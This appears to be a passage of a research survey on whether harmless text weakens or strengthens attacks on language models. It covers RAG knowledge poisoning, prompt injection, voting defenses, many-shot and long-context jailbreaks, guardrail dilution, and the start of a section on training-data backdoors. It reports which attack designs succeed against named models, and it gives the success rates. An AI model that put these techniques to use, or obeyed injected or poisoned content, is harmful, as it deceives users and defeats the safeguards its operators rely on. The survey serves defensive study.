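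The 250 runs are weaker evidence than they seem. In each condition with a known retrieval rate, the search returned the malicious text either always or never, which suggests that the runs reused the same set of logs. Each zero may therefore come from one collection of logs tested many times on five models, and another collection might give a different result. The search also found the disguised log among 100 logs but not among 50, and the plain log among 50 but not among 100, so the archives probably differed in more than size.

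It is also unclear how much text the models read. The search passes on only some of the logs, so a model working with 100 logs doesn't necessarily see ten times as much text as one working with 10. Some of the effect may come from what the search put next to the attack, such as more convincing evidence of real break-ins.

With 10 logs, repeating the malicious entry increased its share of the text, but the attack's success rate fell from 60.4% to 13.6%. This is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on that share. The Emerging Evaluations Project suggests that the models may have treated the repeated entries as noise.

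Small models getting lost in long texts can't explain the difference between this test and *MINE*, because Llama-3.2-3B is smaller than most of the models here and still obeyed 87% of the time in 4,000 words. The form of the output may matter more. In this test, the assistant had to describe the critical anomalies in one paragraph, and the attack succeeded only if that paragraph included the attacker's address. More suspicious events to report leave less room for the malicious one. In *MINE*, the attacker wanted the model to do a separate task, and the filler contained nothing that the user had asked for.

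If this is right, a large number of harmless items protects best when the answer is short and has room for only some of them. An inbox summary is partly like that. But a worker who asks about one topic, or an analyst who narrows a search to a few suspicious events, excludes most of the harmless items. The project warns security teams not to rely on the number of logs for protection, because their everyday work often leaves only a small, relevant set.

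### The attack or the safeguard

The case that added text weakens safeguards is easy to overstate, because MetaSecAlign started at 0% attack success and its result could only stay the same or get worse. Tests that start with a nearly perfect defense will tend to show harm from added text, if they show any effect.

The same reasoning makes the results for undefended models more convincing. The attack's success rate started between 70% and 92%, so a strong diluting effect from benign text would have had plenty of room to show. In both *MINE* and *LongPIBench*, the rate stayed within about six points of where it started. The log test is an exception, and the longer coding tasks may be another. But when a model without safeguards reads a document, a few thousand words of harmless text usually leave the attack about as strong as it was.

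In these tests, the added text therefore weakened safeguards more than anything else, though only some safeguards and only on some models. Warnings placed before the data failed on Llama-3.1-70B, MetaSecAlign's trained resistance failed on full papers, and most of the detectors missed more attacks in larger pieces of text. Repeating the task after the data kept working in longer text until the attacker adapted.

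The worker's assistant probably has some safeguards, so the undefended results don't apply to it directly. Suppose its training stops 95% of the attacks it reads in a test with ten emails, but only 80% in a test with 200. Four times as many of the attacks it reads would then succeed, and the extra mail would have to keep the assistant from reading three quarters of the attacks for the overall success rate to stay the same. These percentages are invented, and the controlled tests in *MINE* stop at about 4,900 tokens, far short of the 60,000 in such an inbox. A developer can find the real figures only by testing the assistant on inboxes as large as its users have.

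## When benign documents outvote a false one

Benign text is more likely to stop a false statement than to stop a malicious instruction. If an attacker's email, one of 200, tells the assistant to forward the sales forecast, the other 199 contain nothing about whether it should. But if the email states that a supplier has a new bank account, some of the others may be old invoices showing the real account number. The model then has two account numbers to choose from, and the benign emails can defeat the attack even though the model treats the false email as evidence.

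Benign emails can outvote a false one only if they answer the question. A thousand newsletters without bank details do not contradict a false account number. Tests of knowledge poisoning therefore have to distinguish passages that contain the true answer from passages merely on the same subject.

### Related passages and passages with the answer

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, drew this distinction early. They took questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO and had a language model write passages supporting a wrong answer to each. They mixed these with two kinds of true text: "untouched" passages, which were the top search results from the original collection, and "guiding" passages, which a language model wrote to lead to the right answer. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to choose between the right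 answer, the wrong one and "I don't know".

In one experiment, adding more untouched passages alongside a single false one hardly improved the models' scores. In another, every model did worse as the number of false passages rose from one to five out of a fixed total of ten. Su and colleagues suspect that the number of false passages matters more than their share, at least when the total is small. Guiding passages did help, most of all when there were many false passages to counter.

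One example shows why the untouched passages gave so little protection. The researchers asked how many episodes the fourth season of the television drama *Chicago Fire* has. The right answer is 23, and the attacker's is 24. After they added five false passages to the collection, the top ten results contained four of them and six untouched passages about ratings, renewals and crossovers with another show. None of the six gives the length of the fourth season, and one mentions that the first season had 24 episodes, which a careless reader could take as support for the attacker's answer. Ten more passages like these would make the prompt longer without giving the model any reason to doubt 24.

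However, the scoring may have hidden a modest effect. Su and colleagues used the F1 score, which here combines the share of right answers among all questions with the share among the questions the model answered. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and gives the attacker's answer to the other 40 has an F1 score of 60. If extra passages changed 20 of those wrong answers to "I don't know", the attack would succeed half as often, but the F1 score would rise only to about 67. A nearly flat score is therefore stronger evidence against a large gain in right answers than against a drop in attack success.

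The models' own memory also gave them evidence against false passages. GPT-4o scored 95 on the Natural Questions set with no passages and 60 with a single false one. Its score rose to 86 when the prompt allowed it to declare the passage wrong and rely on its own judgment. An assistant doesn't remember a supplier's bank account in this way, so only the other emails can contradict the false one.

### Retrieving more passages

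A simple way to add benign text is to raise k, the number of documents that the search passes to the model. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-4o mini on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions and documents. In each of 1,000 trials, they planted one false document and used a second model to judge whether the answer was wrong in the way the attacker wanted.

They compared their own attack, also called MIRAGE, with several older ones. MIRAGE repeatedly revises a false document, using feedback from a model that reads each draft next to the true document. PoisonedRAG's document contains the user's question and a false answer, and PARADOX produces natural-looking text that contradicts the facts. Corpus poisoning is designed mainly to get a document retrieved. The prompt injection in this comparison is an instruction to give a particular false answer. Each cell below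 gives the results for k = 5, 10 and 20.

| Attack | False document retrieved (%) | Success when retrieved (%) | Success in all trials (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 75.7 → 85.9 → 95.1 | 78.3 → 68.1 → 62.8 | 59.3 → 58.5 → 59.7 |
| PoisonedRAG | 69.6 → 84.3 → 93.0 | 56.3 → 46.1 → 43.1 | 39.2 → 38.9 → 40.1 |
| PARADOX | 38.8 → 56.0 → 69.8 | 65.0 → 55.0 → 42.7 | 25.2 → 30.8 → 29.8 |
| Prompt injection | 59.6 → 72.6 → 86.4 | 38.9 → 34.3 → 30.8 | 23.2 → 24.9 → 26.6 |
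| Corpus poisoning | 66.0 → 83.2 → 92.1 | 37.6 → 27.4 → 23.2 | 24.8 → 22.8 → 21.4 |

The third column contains the success rates that Chen and colleagues report. These appear to count only the trials in which the search returned the false document. The paper leaves the rate undefined when an attack is never retrieved, and PARADOX's 65% success rate could not exceed its 39% retrieval rate if all trials were counted. The last column multiplies the two rates to give the share of all trials in which the attack succeeded.

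Chen and colleagues attribute the falling success rates to dilution by benign evidence, and they stress that MIRAGE still succeeded 62.8% of the time at k = 20, almost 20 percentage points more than the next best attack. But a larger k also brings in more of the false documents, and for most of the attacks the two effects roughly cancel out. With MIRAGE, users would have received the false answer to about 59% of these questions at k = 5 and 60% at k = 20. PARADOX and the prompt injection succeeded more often overall at k = 20 than at k = 5, and only corpus poisoning became clearly less effective.

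Dilution may not explain even the drop in the third column. At k = 20, the search returned MIRAGE's document in 194 more trials than at k = 5, but there it ranked sixth or lower and may have fitted the question poorly. If the model had rejected nearly all of these extra documents and kept giving the false answer everywhere it had before, the success rate would have fallen just as much. To measure dilution, the researchers would have to follow the 757 trials in which the model already saw the false document at k = 5.

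The same thing happened when the attacker tried to falsify all the main facts in a document at once. MIRAGE's success rate when its document was retrieved fell from 46.8% at k = 5 to 27.0% at k = 20, but its success rate across all trials was about 19% at both values of k.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CPA-RAG*, came closer to measuring dilution directly, because raising k in their tests added mostly benign passages. They planted five false passages per question, which took up almost every place in the results at k = 5 and about half at k = 10. Averaged over eight models, the attack's success rate fell between k = 5 and k = 10 from 95% to 86% on Natural Questions, from 100% to 90% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 84% on MS MARCO. Adding about five benign passages therefore prevented only about one attack in ten. For GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the success rate was 77% at k = 1, 92% at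 k = 5 and 81% at k = 10.

### Adding correct documents

In most of these tests, nobody checked how many of the extra passages answered the question. The collection in Chen and colleagues' main test had one correct source document for each question, so most of the documents added by a larger k were probably related to the question without answering it. In a further experiment, they controlled the number of correct documents by keeping k at 5 and adding up to four more that stated the same correct information in different words.

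With five correct documents in the collection, MIRAGE's success rate when the false document was retrieved fell from 78.3% to 63.0%. Raising k to 20, which gave the model 15 more documents, had caused almost exactly the same drop. The correct documents also sometimes took the false one's place among the five retrieved. MIRAGE's success rate across all trials therefore fell from 59% to less than 48%, whereas raising k had left it unchanged. For attacks on a whole document, the success rate when retrieved fell from 46.8% to 37.6%.

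The content of the benign documents does protect the model here, but less than "outvote" suggests. When the false document reached the model, possibly alongside as many as four correct ones, the model still gave the false answer nearly two thirds of the time. A model that simply counted documents would have given it much less often.

The wording of the false document mattered about as much as the number of correct ones. Without feedback on how misleading each draft was, Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded 61.4% of the time when the false document was retrieved. The feedback raised this by 17 points, slightly more than the 15-point drop caused by four extra correct documents.

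A demonstration with GPT-5 Thinking suggests how one document can outweigh several others. Chen and colleagues put a false report of a plane crash in Pennsylvania on a website they controlled and included the page among the model's search candidates. Reuters had reported that the crash injured five passengers, but the false page reported no injuries on board and two injured pedestrians, citing invented bulletins from the aviation authorities. The model identified the conflict, favored the false page because its sources looked official, and suggested that the other reports might be early accounts. The researchers describe only two such cases, and the page didn't have to rank in the search results on its own. Still, the false page affected how the model treated the true reports, which wouldn't happen if the model simply counted the documents supporting each version.

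The prompt injection in the table also complicates the contrast between instructions and false statements. Its success rate when retrieved fell by about a fifth as k grew, roughly the same proportion as for MIRAGE. But the injection told the model to give a false answer to the user's question, so true passages could still contradict that answer. They would not contradict an instruction to forward a sales forecast.

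### False documents that avoid the contest

Counter-evidence helps only if it contradicts what the attacker wrote. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, studied an attack called DEJA that doesn't promote any particular false answer. Its document suggests that the sources conflict or that the matter is disputed, and the attack succeeds if the model gives a fluent reply that commits to nothing. The researchers planted one document per question from Natural Questions and measured success at four values of k:

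| Model | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.7% | 96.7% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 93.5% | 95.7% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 92.2% |

Adding more benign passages didn't reduce the attack's success on any of the three models. Judging from the percentages, each model was tested on about 90 questions, so the rise for Mistral-7B amounts to six questions, and slightly better retrieval at larger k could explain some of them. It is safest to treat success as flat.

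A passage with the true answer may do little against this attack because the model can treat it as one side of the alleged dispute. The assistant would tell the worker with the inbox that the records of the supplier's account are inconsistent. That is less dangerous than giving a false account number, but the assistant still fails to answer a question it could have answered from the mail. All three models are small and old, and a newer one might be better at noticing that the dispute is invented.

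In another attack, no single document contains the false answer, which appears only when the model combines planted passages. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of who won the 2018 World Cup. One passage says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games, and another says that the same team won both tournaments. With these two kinds of passage among ten, the attack succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash on 88.0% of questions from Natural Questions, 90.3% from HotpotQA and 83.3% from MS MARCO.

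Eight benign passages therefore gave little protection against two malicious ones. The researchers didn't vary k with this attack, so the result can't show whether fewer benign passages would have protected even less. Zhang and colleagues added phrases to the malicious passages to claim authority or push the model to connect them, and for each question the attacker could try up to 25 variations and see the replies. With one fixed set of phrases, the success rates on the three question sets were 50%, 65% and 22%. PoisonedRAG, the older attack, reached 32%, 76% and 51% with two planted passages, so splitting the false answer was better on only one set until the attacker could adapt the wording.

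Better models were more vulnerable to this attack. On Natural Questions, it succeeded only 46% of the time against Llama-2-7B, which often failed to connect the two passages. The small model's weak reasoning happened to protect it, much as incompetence kept early web agents from completing an attacker's goal.

### Voting by design

The tests so far gave the model all the passages in one prompt and left it to decide how to weigh them. RobustRAG, a defense that Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, uses the benign passages deliberately. It works in these steps:

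1. The search returns k passages, as usual.
2. The model answers the question k times. Each time it sees only one of the passages, and it can reply that the passage doesn't contain the answer.
3. The software discards those empty replies and combines the rest. For short answers, it can count votes and pick the most common one. For longer answers, it can count the keywords that appear in the replies, keep those that appear often enough and have the model write a final answer from them.

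RobustRAG depends on separating the passages, so that a false passage can affect only the reply based on it, and therefore only one vote. In an ordinary prompt, a false passage can also affect how the model reads the true ones, as the invented aviation bulletins did.

This makes a guarantee possible. Suppose that without an attack the true answer would get a votes and the next most common answer b votes. The attacker then gets m false passages into the results, and each takes the place of a benign one. In the worst case, every replaced passage had supported the true answer and every false one supports the runner-up. The true answer then has a − m votes and the runner-up has b + m. The true answer still wins if

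a − m > b + m, or a − b > 2m

To be sure of winning, the true answer must lead by more than twice the number of false passages, because each false passage can take a vote from it and add one to another answer. If ten passages give eight votes for the true answer, one for another answer and one empty reply, the lead is seven. Three false passages can change the result to 5 to 4, which the true answer still wins, but four can make it lose 4 to 5.

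The same reasoning works in reverse for an assistant, which sees only the votes after any attack. If it sees a result of 8 to 1 and knows that at most three of the ten passages are false, the winning answer would also have won without them. The assistant can't infer that limit from the votes, though, because an attacker who planted eight of the ten passages could also produce a result of 8 to 1, for the false answer.

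The guarantee also shows when adding benign passages helps. Suppose a share p of the k benign passages contain the true answer and the rest produce empty replies. The lead is then pk, and the true answer is safe as long as m is less than pk/2. With ten passages and p = 0.8, it is safe against three false ones. With p = 0.2, it isn't guaranteed to be safe against even one, because a false passage could replace one of the two correct ones and produce a tie. Retrieving ten more passages would help if some contained the answer, but if they were all like the passages about *Chicago Fire* ratings, the lead would still be two.

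Li and colleagues tested their attack against RobustRAG, with the false passages already among those retrieved:

| Passages retrieved | False passages among them | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 5 | 68% |

With one false passage, the attack succeeded only 11 to 13% of the time. It is hard to say how much of this was due to voting, because the main tests without a defense used five false passages per question. But the rate is far below the 77% the attack reached when GPT-4o was given only a single false passage. Doubling the number of retrieved passages from five to ten lowered the rate by only two points, perhaps because few of the additional passages contained the answer.

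The guarantee doesn't cover the last two rows. When all five passages are false, there are no true votes to count. When five of ten are false, even a unanimous 10 to 0 vote without the attack would not have been enough, because the lead must be more than twice the number of false passages, and ten is exactly twice five. In practice, some of the benign passages would also give no answer, while the false ones would all support the same answer.

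### What voting costs

RobustRAG needs at least one call to the model for each of the k passages, while an ordinary system needs one call in total. Ten passages take ten calls, plus an eleventh if the model writes the final answer from keywords. The model reads each passage only once either way, so the total amount of text grows much less than tenfold, and the calls can run at the same time. Summarizing 200 emails would still take 200 separate calls, and it's not clear what a vote would decide, since each email is supposed to contribute something different to the summary.

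The more serious drawback is that the model can't combine documents. Suppose one email names the supplier that won a contract and another gives that supplier's account number. If the worker asks which account to pay for the contract, neither email answers the question alone, so both produce empty replies. Zhang and colleagues met this problem when they tested a similar defense of their own, HODOR, against their attack, InceptionRAG. HODOR answers from each document separately and takes a majority vote. It reduced the attack's success on all the question sets, since neither planted passage states the false answer alone. But it also made the system noticeably less accurate on harmless questions from HotpotQA, many of which require facts from two passages.

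This may also explain why the keyword-counting defense that Dahal and Xiong tested on HotpotQA introduced the attacker's answer as often as it removed it. When a question needs two true passages, each may produce an empty reply on its own, so a false passage that states a complete answer gets the only vote.

Voting can also reject new information that is true. If the supplier really does change banks, one recent email will contain the new account number and nine old invoices will contain the previous one, so a majority vote picks the old number. The assistant could give recent emails more weight, but an attacker's email is usually recent too, so the worker needs to check with the supplier.

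Voting depends on a majority among the passages that the search returns, and the size of the archive is a poor guide to that. An archive of 100,000 emails may contain only three that mention the supplier's account. If an attacker sends four more with a false account number, all seven can appear in the top ten results, and the false number wins by four votes to three.

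## When volume helps the attacker

In most of the tests so far, the attacker controlled one item or a few, and the harmless text came from other people. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The user can fill the whole context window, and jailbreaks have succeeded by filling it with hundreds of examples of bad behavior or with a large amount of harmless text.

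### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes a prompt that lists English words with their French translations, after which the model translates the next English word. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it usually improves with more examples.

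A many-shot attack uses this ability against the model's safety training. The prompt contains many examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, followed by the attacker's own question. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, while 256 worked consistently. In a test that asked the models about malign traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models. On questions about weapons, disinformation and similar subjects, harmful answers were still becoming more common at the longest prompt length, nearly 70,000 tokens.

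Early chat models could not have read such prompts. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and a year later some held a million or more. Shrinking the window again would stop the attack, but users would lose the benefit of long inputs.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the attack's strength follows a simple formula:

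−E[log P(harmful response | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful response after n examples, and E is the average over many questions and sets of examples. Because of the minus sign, the left side shrinks as the response becomes more likely and would reach zero if the response were certain. C sets the starting point, and the exponent α determines how quickly extra examples take effect. K is a floor. If it is above zero, no number of examples makes the response certain.

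Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is 0. After one example, the left side is 10, a probability of about 0.005%. After 25 examples it is 2, or 14%, and after 100 it is 1, or 37%. If further training doubles C, the attacker needs 400 examples to reach 37%. If training halves α instead, the attacker needs 10,000, and if it reduces α to zero, extra examples don't raise the probability at all.

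Safety training mostly changed C. Supervised training, in which a model imitates good replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards them, both made harmful responses less likely at the start but did not lower α. Anil and colleagues then trained models to reply harmlessly to many-shot attacks with up to ten examples and tested them with up to 30. The curve again shifted without flattening, so an attacker needed a longer prompt but could still expect to succeed if the context window was long enough.

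They suspect that the attack relies on the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. Performance on harmless tasks, such as general knowledge and logic questions, also followed power laws, and larger models learned faster from both harmful and harmless examples. These similarities are some evidence for a shared mechanism, but two different mechanisms could also produce power laws. If the mechanism is shared, developers may find it hard to flatten the curve for harmful examples without damaging ordinary in-context learning.

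### What became of the attack

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 4,000 conversations. These included many-shot attacks in several formats, each ending in a proper reply. After 48 examples of an assistant insulting people, the original model replied appropriately in 3 to 4% of cases and the retrained one in 97 to 100%. On three of the four sets of attacks they tested, extra examples no longer made a bad response more likely. On the fourth they still did, and the researchers estimate that the retrained model would start to fail at around 256 examples.

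The retrained model could still learn a harmless task from examples, which suggests that developers can remove one ability without the other. But the tests stopped at 8,192 tokens, whereas Anil and colleagues had tested the attack with hundreds of examples on much larger models.

Checking or changing the prompt also helps. In one test with 205 examples, adding a warning before and after the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. *Rapid Response* (2024) reports that classifiers which screen incoming prompts easily stopped the plain version of the attack, but it also reports a way around the classifier it used.

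The attack still works on some recent models. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) ran it with 256 examples as a baseline for its own attack. Averaged over two sets of harmful requests, it succeeded 68.5% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 44% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 2.5% against each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5, and never against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since. The wide spread suggests that the developer's defenses against the attack matter a great deal, and that a long context window alone doesn't make a model vulnerable.

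### Harmless examples among harmful ones

We can't infer from the power law whether 199 harmless emails protect a model from one malicious email. In a many-shot attack, almost all of the text is malicious, so going from five examples to 256 adds malicious text but leaves its share about the same. To test dilution, researchers would have to keep the harmful examples fixed and add harmless ones.

Anil and colleagues tested a similar defense. They put examples of an assistant refusing harmful questions in front of the 205 harmful examples. The attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%, even though the refusals directly contradicted the harmful pattern, much as a true document contradicts a false one.

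Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks*, tested models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families on 50 harmful requests. They preceded each request with up to 128,000 tokens of harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, or an equal mix. The mixed prompt worked about as well as the fully harmful one, and better on some models, although it contained about half as much harmful material at any given length. This suggests that neither the amount nor the share of harmful material was decisive.

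The harmless examples also worked without the harmful ones, so this result doesn't mean that the harmful half overcame the harmless half. At every length tested, the Llama models gave more harmful replies to prompts that contained only harmless questions and answers than to prompts full of harmful ones. Paul Graham's essays, which Kamradt used for his needle test, also worked, as did a single example repeated hundreds of times and meaningless text in mock Latin.

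Kim and colleagues conclude that the length of the prompt matters more than its content. They filled the same length with about 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples, and the success rate varied more with the length than with the number of examples. Anil and colleagues couldn't have separated these two effects in their main tests, because each added example made the prompt longer.

Safety training may explain why harmless filler worked better for attackers than harmful examples on the Llama models. Before Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, harmful examples were the more effective filler, and the model resisted harmless ones well. After the training, it resisted harmful examples better and harmless ones worse. Perhaps the model had learned to treat a long list of harmful answers as a warning sign, which is missing when the answers are harmless.

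The tests with harmless filler also included an instruction to drop the model's safety rules, which is an attack in its own right. When Kim and colleagues used an ordinary instruction with harmful examples, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The filler therefore seems to have strengthened an attack that was already partly working. The tests don't show that a long, harmless document alone will make a model answer harmful questions.

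The attack's success also did not rise steadily with length. With the hostile instruction and harmful examples, it peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit. When the filler was ordinary prose, the first peak usually came later, at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. A tester who compared only two lengths could have found that filler helps the attacker, hurts the attacker or makes no difference.

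### A harmful request in harmless text

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, left out the hostile instruction. They took 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set for testing jailbreaks, and surrounded each with harmless, educational text on a related subject. The table compares this with the bare request and with a many-shot attack:

| Model | Request alone | With harmless text | Many-shot attack |
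|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

Harmless text more than doubled the success rate on Llama and nearly doubled it on Qwen. It also worked better on both models than a prompt full of harmful examples. The rise on Gemini was small, about five requests out of 80, and Mistral's rate fell slightly.

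The decline for Mistral is easier to understand after separating two things that the text can affect:

P(harmful result) = P(no refusal) × P(completing the request | no refusal)

As the text grew, Mistral's safety training became less effective, and the model refused less often. It also became worse at doing what the request asked, because it had difficulty with long prompts. This happened to offset nearly all of the effect of fewer refusals.

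The position of the request also mattered. With 20,000 tokens of text, the attack worked best when the request came at the beginning. On Llama, both the success rate and the share of replies without a refusal fell steadily as the request moved towards the end. Qwen refused least often when the request was in the middle, but produced the fewest harmful results there, probably because it had trouble finding the request. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers put the user's request at the end of long prompts, which takes almost no effort.

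This differs from the usual pattern for injected instructions, which tended to work better at the end of a document than at the beginning. But the harmful request in a jailbreak is itself the user's task, so it doesn't have to compete with that task as an injected instruction does. The attack only has to avoid a refusal.

The subject of the added text also mattered. On Llama, random web page code had much less effect than text related to the request. Shah and colleagues suggest that a model largely ignores irrelevant text, while related text draws attention away from the harmful request. This matches the results for search and attention, where text similar to the target interfered most.

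When He and Li tried the attack on five recent models, it succeeded at most 3% of the time. However, the prompt and reply together averaged only about 3,000 tokens, far less than the 20,000 tokens of text in the position test. At this shorter length, even on Qwen2.5-7B the attack succeeded 30% of the time rather than 42.5%, with the same 80 HarmBench requests. The low rates on recent models are encouraging, but they may not hold when the text is much longer.

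### Agents that refuse less and do less

For much longer prompts, the best evidence comes from agents. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks that use tools, along with harmless versions of those tasks. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. In the main test, the padding consisted of random tokens placed after the task.

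The four models reacted in different ways:

- **Grok 4 Fast** refused about 80% of harmful tasks without padding and far fewer with 200,000 tokens of it. The paper gives the final rate as about 10% in one place and as half the original rate in another.
- **GPT-4.1-nano** refused more often, with a rise from about 5% to about 40%.
- **GPT-5** refused most harmful tasks at every length tested.
- **DeepSeek-V3.1** refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens, and did somewhat more of the harmful work. Near the limit of its context window, its refusals jumped.

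Grok's drop in refusals is less alarming than it looks, because at 200,000 tokens the agent could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and its score on harmful ones fell by about two-thirds. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. An agent that has lost track of its task may say that it can't help, which counts as a refusal in the scoring.

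The most dangerous lengths are therefore those at which a model refuses less often but can still carry out the task. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this range seems to have extended to about 50,000 tokens. Better recall over long texts will tend to widen the range unless developers also train the model to refuse at those lengths. GPT-5's steady refusals suggest that developers can do this, at least for requests as openly harmful as those in AgentHarm.

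The effect of position was the reverse of that in the HarmBench tests. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok did better on harmful tasks when the padding came before the task. An agent making several tool calls has to keep track of its instructions, which was harder when a lot of text separated them from the work. A single written answer requires less of this, so in the HarmBench tests the weaker refusals may have mattered more than the lost ability.

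### The same passage, diluted and repeated

Many companies supplement the model's refusals with guardrails, which are separate classifiers that flag harmful content in prompts and replies. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails on harmful passages surrounded by harmless Wikipedia text, at total lengths from 256 to about 32,000 words. They first filtered the Wikipedia text to remove anything a guardrail would flag.

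They also ran the control that most studies of long texts lack. In a second set of inputs, they reached the same lengths by repeating the harmful passage, so that the text grew but the harmful share stayed at 100%. These are the average shares of harmful inputs that the guardrails caught:

| How the text reached its length | 256 words | About 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text around the passage | 76.0% | 25.1% |
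| The harmful passage repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% |

Detection fell by 51 points with harmless text and by 18 with repetition, so length alone caused some of the loss, but dilution caused most of it. This shows dilution more clearly than any of the injection tests do, and here the benign text diluted a safeguard. That helps an attacker, because the guardrails usually caught a malicious passage on its own but usually missed it in a long text.

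Longer inputs weakened some guardrails much more than others. WildGuard caught 86% of the harmful inputs at the shortest length and almost none at the longest. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell only from 84% to 69%, so this weakness isn't inevitable. Cutting the text into chunks and checking each one, which raises the harmful share within a chunk, recovered part of the loss. For an inbox, that would mean checking each email separately, although more checks mean more chances of a false alarm.

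### Why refusals weaken

One explanation is that harmless text dilutes a signal inside the model that leads it to refuse. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) describes how researchers measure this signal. They subtract the model's average internal state on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, and call the difference the refusal direction. The further a new input moves the state in that direction, the more strongly the model tends to refuse. Changing the state along that direction can cause or suppress refusals.

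*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) applies this to reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before they answer. According to the paper, harmful tokens strengthen the refusal signal and harmless tokens weaken it. If a model first reasons at length about a harmless puzzle, the signal from a harmful request can fall below the level that triggers a refusal. The paper calls this "refusal dilution".

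A toy calculation shows how a model could read a harmful request but fail to refuse it. Suppose a harmful request of 50 tokens contributes a signal of 1 per token, harmless text contributes 0, and the model refuses if the average across the whole text is above 0.01. The model then stops refusing once the text reaches 5,000 tokens, but if it has good recall, it can still find the request and carry it out.

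In the six guardrails that Chen and colleagues examined internally, attention to the harmful passage fell by only a factor of three to five while the text became 128 times as long. Real models therefore don't take a plain average, and some attention heads evidently kept attending to the passage. Still, the drop in attention coincided with a weaker "unsafe" signal and fewer detections.

Two interventions suggest that the link is partly causal. When the researchers let the guardrails see only the harmful passage, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they kept the same amount of random filler instead, detection fell to 24.0%, so the gain did not come from shortening the text. Multiplying attention to the harmful passage by eight in a small set of heads raised detection by 6.4 points, while doing the same in randomly chosen heads had no benefit. This gain was modest, so reduced attention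 in those heads explains only part of the problem.

A second explanation is that long prompts differ from those used in safety training. Shah and colleagues point out that in this training a refusal usually comes directly after the harmful request, while in their attack thousands of tokens separate the two. This would explain why the attack was less successful when the request came at the end of the prompt. It also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that even meaningless text weakened the models' defenses, though such text would also dilute a refusal signal.

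*LongGuard* used repeated passages to separate the effects of dilution and length on guardrails, and found that dilution mattered more. Nobody has run an equally clean test on refusals in chat models or agents. Such a test would repeat the harmful request to reach the desired prompt length. If the model kept refusing, dilution would be the better explanation for its failures when harmless text surrounds the request, whereas if it stopped refusing, length would be the better explanation.

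### Who chooses the filler

In the jailbreak tests, the person making the harmful request also controls all the text around it. Shah and colleagues weakened refusals most when that text was related to the request and the request came first. An attacker whose email is one of 200 in an inbox doesn't choose the other 199 or their order. Random web page code had much less effect on Llama than related text, so the other emails will probably weaken refusals less than text chosen for the purpose.

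However, search makes the surrounding text less random. An assistant that looks for emails about one project fills its context window with mail on that subject, and if the malicious email is about the same project, the emails around it will resemble it. An attacker can also choose some of the filler by writing a very long email. None of these studies tested either case.

The instruction's content also matters, because training a model to refuse harmful requests helps only if the request looks harmful. An instruction to delete the company's files may trigger a refusal, though long text could make that refusal less reliable. An instruction to forward the sales forecast is an everyday work request, so to decline it, the model has to detect that it came from an email and not from the user. That is a separate kind of resistance, and MetaSecAlign's also failed on full-length papers.

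## Whether volume protects training data

An attacker can also target a model before anyone uses it by planting documents in its training data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of examples, often questions with good replies. A few poisoned documents in a pretraining set look even more outnumbered than one malicious email among 199 harmless ones.

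Attackers who poison training data usually want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests rarely reveal the backdoor. If dilution worked, the same poisoned documents would have less effect as the developer added clean ones.

### A percentage or a fixed number

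Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) challenged this assumption.

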